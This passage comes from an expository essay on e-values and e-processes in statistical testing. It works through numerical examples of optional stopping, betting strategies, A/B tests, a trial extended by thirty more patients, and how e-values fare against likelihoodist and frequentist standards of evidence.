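But a researcher who can stop early may need fewer observations on average. Suppose the data are normal with standard deviation 1, and the researcher wants to test a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.25. A one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power needs 99 observations. If the researcher instead stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, the same power requires allowing up to about 144 observations. The average experiment uses only about 84 of these if the true mean is 0.25, but almost every experiment uses all 144 if it is 0. The savings therefore depend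 on how often the true mean is 0.25.

An e-process with a poor betting strategy still has its error guarantee, but it may never grow. The usual advice is to maximize the average *logarithm* of the wealth under the rival hypothesis, because maximizing the average wealth itself can lead to ruin. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the highest average comes from betting everything on heads every time, but a bettor who does this has about a 94 percent chance of being broke after ten tosses.

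For a simple rival, the likelihood ratio maximizes the average log wealth. As with Wald's test, we can estimate the average number of tosses needed to reach a target wealth by dividing the log of the target by the average growth in log wealth per toss. If the rival and the true probability of heads are both 0.6, the estimate for a wealth of 20 is about 149 tosses.

A bettor who doesn't know the probability of heads will need more tosses. If heads come up 60 percent of the time, a bettor who backs 0.6 has more than 20 units after 150 tosses. The equally weighted mixture takes about 280 tosses to reach 20 units. A bettor who backs 0.75 loses money.

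The guarantee doesn't cover trying many betting strategies on the finished data and reporting the one that made the most money, which Ramdas and colleagues call "e-hacking". To keep the guarantee, a bettor can divide the money among the strategies beforehand. After eight straight heads, a bettor who staked one unit on a heads probability of 0.75 has 25.6 units, and one who staked it on 0.25 has almost nothing. Someone who put half a unit on each has 12.8, which isn't enough to reject at the 5 percent level.

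### Stopping on information outside the game

An e-process's guarantee covers stopping rules that use only the information available to the bettor. In some useful games, the bettor sees only part of the data, and the guarantee can fail if the experimenter uses the rest to decide when to stop.

*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of testing whether tosses are independent with the same unknown probability. The bettor sees only a score between 0 and 1 for how unusual each toss is compared with the ones so far. If the null hypothesis is true, these scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so a ticket that pays 1/2 plus the next score is fair to someone who has seen only the earlier scores. Someone who has seen the tosses knows more about the next score and can use that knowledge to choose a good moment to quit.

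In a simulation of 10,000 coin-toss sequences with a 0.3 probability of heads, each sequence stopped at the first run of five tails. The wealth at stopping averaged 1.39, even though the null hypothesis was true. With universal inference, which allows stopping rules based on the tosses, it averaged 0.25.

The effect would be largest when researchers combine experiments. If ten independent experiments each had an average e-value of 1.39, the product of their e-values would average about 27 instead of at most 1.

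A test that rejects when the e-value reaches 20 would keep its type I error guarantee, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 under the null, whatever the reason for stopping. Ramdas and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee holds at any random time, even one chosen afterwards. Outside information can therefore make the e-value misleading on average without raising the test's type I error rate.

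The Bayesian t-test with the right-Haar prior has the same weakness. It uses only the ratios between observations, so its error guarantee as an e-process holds for stopping rules based on those ratios but not for rules based on the observations' actual sizes.

Choe and Ramdas repair such e-processes by taking the highest wealth so far and reducing it with an "adjuster". One suitable adjuster turns a highest wealth of x into

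(x − 1 − ln x) / (ln x)²

The result averages at most 1 whatever information the experimenter used to decide when to stop. A peak of 1,000 shrinks to about 21. This is a large loss, but the factor lost grows slowly compared with the wealth, so strong evidence can still produce a large result.

### Online experiments

In an A/B test, a company shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page at random and compares, say, how many people buy something. If a team checks an ordinary p-value every day for four weeks, those 28 looks raise its chance of finding a "significant" difference between two identical pages from 5 percent to somewhere between 19 and 32 percent.

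In a 2022 paper, Ramesh Johari, Pete Koomen, Leonid Pekelis and David Walsh proposed "always valid" p-values for monitoring these tests. These p-values are anytime-valid, so a team can watch them continuously and stop the test when it likes.

The fair-coin game applies if the website assigns each visitor to a page by a fair coin toss, because each purchase is then equally likely to come from either page when the pages are equally good. Suppose 61 of the first 100 purchases come from the new page. The ordinary p-value is 0.035 for a team that had planned on 100 purchases, but the equally weighted mixture has a wealth of only 1.4. With 66 purchases from the new page, the wealth is 21.6, and the team can declare a difference even if it hadn't decided in advance how long to run the test.

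For other measures, such as average visitor spending, the analyst may have to estimate quantities that the exact formula requires. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) explains why small errors in these estimates can cause serious problems over a long experiment. Suppose each ticket pays 1.001 on average instead of 1. The expected wealth is about 1.05 after 50 tickets, which hardly matters, but about 22,000 after 10,000. The paper therefore guarantees the error rate only approximately and only up to a time limit, which can be longer when the estimates are better.

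## How e-processes fare by likelihoodist and frequentist standards

Once the bettor has chosen a strategy, the value of an e-process depends on the data and not on the stopping rule. Its error guarantee is also anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at every stopping time. Likelihoodists and error statisticians may still want more from a measure of evidence.

Chugg and colleagues compared p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values on 21 criteria, most of which come from the three traditions of statistical evidence. Two of those colleagues, Ramdas and Grünwald, are leading developers of e-values and so have a stake in the result, but they warn readers not to treat the list as a scorecard. Six of the criteria concern stopping, continuing and things that could have happened but didn't.

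In the table, "yes" means a measure keeps a clear meaning and gives valid error rates. "Meaning only" means it keeps a clear meaning but doesn't always give valid error rates. The last two columns show whether all e-values and e-processes meet the criterion and whether at least some do.

| Criterion | P-value | Likelihood ratio (simple hypotheses) | Bayes factor (fixed prior) | Bayes factor (default prior) | All e-values and e-processes | Some |
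|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulates over a fixed number of experiments | Yes | Yes | Meaning only | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| It also accumulates if each result affects whether another experiment follows | No | Yes | Meaning only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled data and separate batches give the same total | No | Yes | Meaning only | No | No | Yes |
| Further experiments that nobody ran don't matter | No | Yes | Meaning only | No | Yes | Yes |
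| Other unrealised possibilities don't matter | No | Yes | Meaning only | No | No | Partly |
| The reason for stopping an experiment doesn't matter | No | Yes | Meaning only | No | No | Yes |

The likelihood ratio meets all six criteria, but only when both hypotheses are simple. A Bayes factor with a fixed prior handles composite hypotheses but lacks valid error rates. A default prior may depend on the eventual number of studies, so the Bayes factor may be undefined while that number is uncertain. Chugg and colleagues also considered the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rival hypothesis. Its value doesn't change with the stopping rule, but they did not count this in its favor because it has neither valid error rates nor a clear justification under optional stopping.

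E-values fail the third criterion when researchers design a new bet for each batch. Suppose two teams each toss a coin four times, get four heads, and spread their bets evenly over all probabilities of heads. Each team has an e-value of 3.2, and the product is 10.2. A single team that tossed eight heads would have an e-value of 28.4, because it would have used the first four tosses to adjust its bets on the rest. Both 10.2 and 28.4 are valid e-values for eight heads. E-values also fail the last criterion if researchers design them only for a complete batch, because they are then undefined partway through.

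Every e-value meets three of the six criteria. Two of these three come from outside the three traditions: the one on optional continuation and the one on experiments that nobody ran. Researchers first developed e-values partly to handle optional continuation.

### Thirty more patients

Chugg and colleagues develop the example of the boss who pays for 30 more patients after a promising trial with 50. They suppose the first 50 patients gave a p-value of 0.1, when the researchers had hoped for 0.05.

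If the treatment does nothing, 5 percent of such trials reach a p-value of 0.05 or less with the first 50 patients and stop there. The total error rate will therefore exceed 5 percent if extended trials have any chance of reporting 0.05 or less. Suppose the boss extends every trial with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.2, and the researchers then calculate an ordinary p-value from all 80 patients. With normally distributed data, another 1.9 percent of trials become significant, for a total of 6.9 percent. R. A. Fisher's method of combining p-values by adding their logarithms doesn't help either, because it assumes that both batches were certain to be collected.

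In a variation, the researchers tell the boss only that the result is promising. He agrees to pay for more patients, then hears that the p-value is 0.1 and changes his mind. The trial ends with 50 patients, as planned, but Chugg and colleagues say that the p-value is invalid because the boss would have paid if it had been, say, 0.06, and the p-value's guarantee applies across all the results the researchers might have reported. If he would have extended any trial with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1, about 5.9 percent of trials of a useless treatment would end with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

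This verdict seems a little too strong. At most 10 percent of these trials would report 0.1 or less, because the extension can only move trials out of that group. The guarantee fails at 0.05 only because the researchers would have reported an ordinary p-value for an extended trial. Under Mayo's rule, which counts the chances of significance at earlier looks, the p-value for an extended trial would always be above 0.05. The 0.1 could then stand, but extending the trial with the boss's money could never have produced a significant result.

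E-values avoid this problem. Suppose each patient provides a measurement with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 if the treatment does nothing. The researchers bet on a mean of 0.3. If the first 50 patients give a two-sided p-value of 0.1 in the treatment's favour, the e-value is about 3.5. If the next 30 measurements average 0.3, they have an e-value of 3.9, and multiplying the two e-values gives about 13. If they average 0 instead, the product is about 0.9. If the boss doesn't pay, the e-value stays at 3.5.

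To see why the guarantee survives, call the two e-values E₁ and E₂. If the treatment does nothing, E₂ averages at most 1 whatever happened in the first batch. Extending the trial multiplies E₁ by something that averages at most 1, and not extending it leaves E₁ unchanged. The final value therefore averages at most 1 under any policy the boss might have. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) cites as an advantage of e-values that they remain meaningful when parts of the sampling plan are unknown or unknowable. Here, even the boss may not know what he would have done with a p-value of 0.06.

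This makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis. If the researchers had planned on 80 patients and got the more favourable results above, they could reject it at the 5 percent level with the ordinary p-value of 0.02, but not with an e-value of 13.

Researchers who have only p-values and must convert them to e-values lose more evidential strength. With the formula 1/(2√p), p-values of 0.1 and 0.01 from the two batches give a combined e-value of 7.9, equivalent to a p-value of 0.13. Fisher's method would give 0.008 if both batches had been certain to happen.

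### Strict and loose likelihood principles

Chugg and colleagues distinguish two versions of the likelihood principle. Under the strict version, which is the usual one, results with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence. Some e-processes violate it. For example, a bettor with 1 unit might bet three quarters of it on heads and the rest on tails for the first toss, at even odds, and bet nothing on the second. Heads then tails leaves them with 1.5 units, and tails then heads leaves them with 0.5, although both sequences have the likelihood θ(1−θ).

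The loose version requires only that the evidence never exceed some likelihood ratio with a member of the null hypothesis in the denominator. Every e-value satisfies it. Let p(x) be the probability of result x under a member of the null hypothesis, E(x) the e-value for that result, and m the average of E under p, which is at most 1. If m is above zero:

1. Define q(x) = p(x)E(x)/m. These values are never negative and add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution.
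2. Rearranging gives E(x) = m × q(x)/p(x), which is at most q(x)/p(x).

(If m is zero, E is zero for every result that is possible under p, and we can take q = p.)

For the bettor who bets only on the first toss, q is the odd hypothesis that the first toss has a 3/4 chance of landing heads and the second is fair. The bettor's wealth equals the likelihood ratio of q against a fair coin.

The reciprocal of a p-value doesn't satisfy even the loose version. Ramdas and Wang explain why it exaggerates the evidence using bets that pay 1/r if the p-value is at most r, and nothing otherwise. Each bet is fair if r is chosen in advance, but 1/p is the payoff of the best bet chosen after seeing the p-value. A p-value of 0.1 is therefore much weaker evidence than an e-value of 10.

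The loose principle is unlikely to satisfy a likelihoodist, and Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that it may not satisfy "ardent" ones. The proof constructs the rival q from the e-value, so it would work for any bet that is fair or unfavourable, however strange. If the null hypothesis is composite, the same e-value may also need a different rival for each of its members.

### What the meter could have shown

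Pratt's story of the broken voltmeter is about readings that never occurred. Such readings do not affect a likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses, which requires only the probabilities of what did happen. But an e-process is defined on a sequence of recorded observations, so the analyst normally has to know what could have been recorded.

A small example shows how this can matter. Suppose a meter gives a low, middle or high reading, and a faulty version of it can't tell middle from high. The null hypothesis allows two distributions, A and B. The e-values below are numeraires, which have the highest average logarithm of any e-values under the rival hypothesis.

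| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Probability under B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Probability under the rival | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| E-value with a working meter | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| E-value with the faulty meter | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A low reading gives an e-value of 1.33 with the working meter and 1.25 with the faulty one, even though both meters show low readings correctly. The values differ because an e-value must average at most 1 under both A and B, and this average includes the readings that didn't occur.

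Universal inference seems to avoid the problem here, because it gives 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, with either meter. But Chugg and colleagues consider it unclear whether e-processes can be extended to arbitrary events when the hypotheses are composite, so they say that e-processes only partly satisfy the strict likelihood principle.

### More evidence against less

In the same example, a low reading from the working meter gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 against A alone and 1.25 against B alone, while the numeraire against "A or B" is 1.33. So there is more evidence against "A or B" than against B, which makes no sense, because "A or B" is true whenever B is.

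Statisticians call a measure incoherent if it does this. According to Chugg and colleagues, *Coherent testing and safe testing* (Bickel, 2024) pointed out that the numeraire is incoherent. It was a contribution to the Royal Statistical Society's discussion of the original "safe testing" paper. Chugg and colleagues answer that some e-values are coherent, including those from universal inference, and that p-values and Bayes factors can be incoherent too.

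In *The E-measure*, Koning (2026), who works on e-values but did not co-write the comparison, makes coherence a requirement. He proposes setting the evidence against a broad hypothesis equal to the smallest evidence against any of the narrower hypotheses that make it up. Suppose the evidence is 4 against one simple hypothesis, 2 against another and 1 against "either of them". His rule would raise the 1 to 2. This keeps the error guarantee because the smaller of the two e-values can't exceed the e-value against whichever hypothesis is true, and that e-value averages at most 1.

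Koning proves that, under some conditions on the set of hypotheses, any valid and coherent set of e-values either already has this form or can be improved by a change of this kind. Coherence can still reduce the evidence in a particular problem. With the working meter, taking the smaller of the two likelihood ratios gives 1.25, 0.42 and 0.63 for the three readings, all below the numeraire.

### Which bet is the evidence?

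Suppose three bettors each start with one unit, which they can bet against the hypothesis that white-eyed and red-eyed flies are equally common. After nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, a bettor who backed a white-eyed proportion of 3/4 has 4.8 units, one who spread their money evenly over all proportions has 1.4, and one who never bet still has 1. All three amounts are valid e-values, so a likelihoodist can reasonably ask which one measures the evidence.

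Chugg and colleagues reply that other measures have this problem too, since several p-values are usually available and a Bayes factor depends on the prior. They concede that the problem is somewhat less serious for p-values. Frequentists broadly agree that a good test has high power, and in simple cases one test may have the highest power against every rival. Developers of e-values agree less on whether the goal should be to make the average logarithm of the e-value grow fast, and this goal has several versions when the rival is composite.

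Polson and colleagues, who approach the subject as Bayesians, distinguish whether an e-process is valid from how well it represents evidence. They show that if the analyst chooses priors over both hypotheses and scores predictions by the logarithm of their probability, the unique best measure of evidence is the ratio of the two hypotheses' likelihoods, each averaged over that hypothesis's prior. This determines which number to report only for analysts willing to choose priors. If the null hypothesis is composite, the ratio's error guarantee holds only on average over the null's prior.

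Koning's work suggests an answer that a likelihoodist may prefer. He observes that the reciprocal of the likelihood can itself serve as a set of e-values, one for each simple hypothesis. In the fly example, we can compare each bettor's wealth against two proportions:

| Bettor's strategy | Wealth against 0.5 | Wealth against 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back 3/4 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Spread evenly | 1.43 | 0.54 | 2.6 |

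The bettor's own predictions cancel, leaving the likelihood ratio for 0.6 against 0.5. Analysts who bet differently will therefore agree on every comparison between simple hypotheses, as long as each analyst uses the same predictions in all of their own games.

Likelihoodists also object to the idea of evidence against a single hypothesis, because they hold that evidence is always comparative. A small e-value needn't favour the null hypothesis, since the bettor may have bet badly, and a large one needn't favour any rival hypothesis that people believe.

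Chugg and colleagues accept this and give an example in which it seems harmless. In 2005, Ryabko and Monarev tested random number generators by compressing their output with programs such as zip. If the bits are independent fair coin tosses, a lossless compression code is unlikely to shorten them much. Each bit saved doubles the e-value, so saving ten bits gives an e-value of 1,024. This is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, but nobody would conclude that zip describes how the generator works.

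Bernoulli had no rival theory about the planets' orbits either, and Barnard thought that the stopping rule matters in such cases. An e-process can avoid this dependence on the stopping rule because the bets determine how much each result counts as it arrives. The investigator needs some idea of what to bet on, but not a theory that might be true.

### Equal evidence from unequal experiments

Neither Fletcher nor Chugg and colleagues apply Fletcher's two reliability standards to e-processes, so the application here is our own. His minimum standard limits how often an experiment supports a false hypothesis or fails to support a true one. If we count an e-process value of at least k as support for rejecting the null hypothesis, Ville's inequality limits the probability of false support to 1/k under any stopping rule, even when the null is composite.

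An e-process can't guarantee the other half of the standard, a good chance of finding evidence against the null hypothesis when it is false. That chance depends on the bets and on how much data the experimenter collects. Someone who stops after one toss will rarely find much evidence against it.

His comparative standard causes more trouble. Under it, experiments can't provide equal evidence from the same data if their reliability differs too much. Suppose two experimenters test whether a coin is fair, and both bet on a 3/4 probability of heads. One plans exactly eight tosses. The other plans to keep tossing until the e-process reaches 25.6. Both get eight heads in a row and stop with an e-process value of 25.6. The table shows each plan's chance of getting at least that value.

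| | Exactly eight tosses | Toss until 25.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.4% | 2.6% to 3.9% |
| The coin lands heads 3/4 of the time | 10% | 100% |

If the coin is fair, the chances under any two stopping rules can differ by at most 3.9 percentage points, because both must be between zero and 1/25.6. If it is biased, the chances under these two plans differ by 90 points, far more than the 25 points tolerated in Fletcher's example, so treating the results as equal evidence violates his standard. As in his fly experiment, the violation occurs because the plan with no fixed sample size is much better at detecting a real effect. It is hard to see why this should make the eight heads obtained under that plan weaker evidence of bias.

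An error statistician has a stronger complaint about the fair-coin results. The one-sided p-value for eight heads in eight planned tosses is 1/256, or 0.004, while the anytime-valid p-value is 1/25.6, or 0.039, under both plans. The e-process limits the error probability for every stopping rule, but an error statistician wants the error probability of the rule the experimenter actually used. One who knows the plan was eight tosses has good reason to prefer the ordinary p-value.
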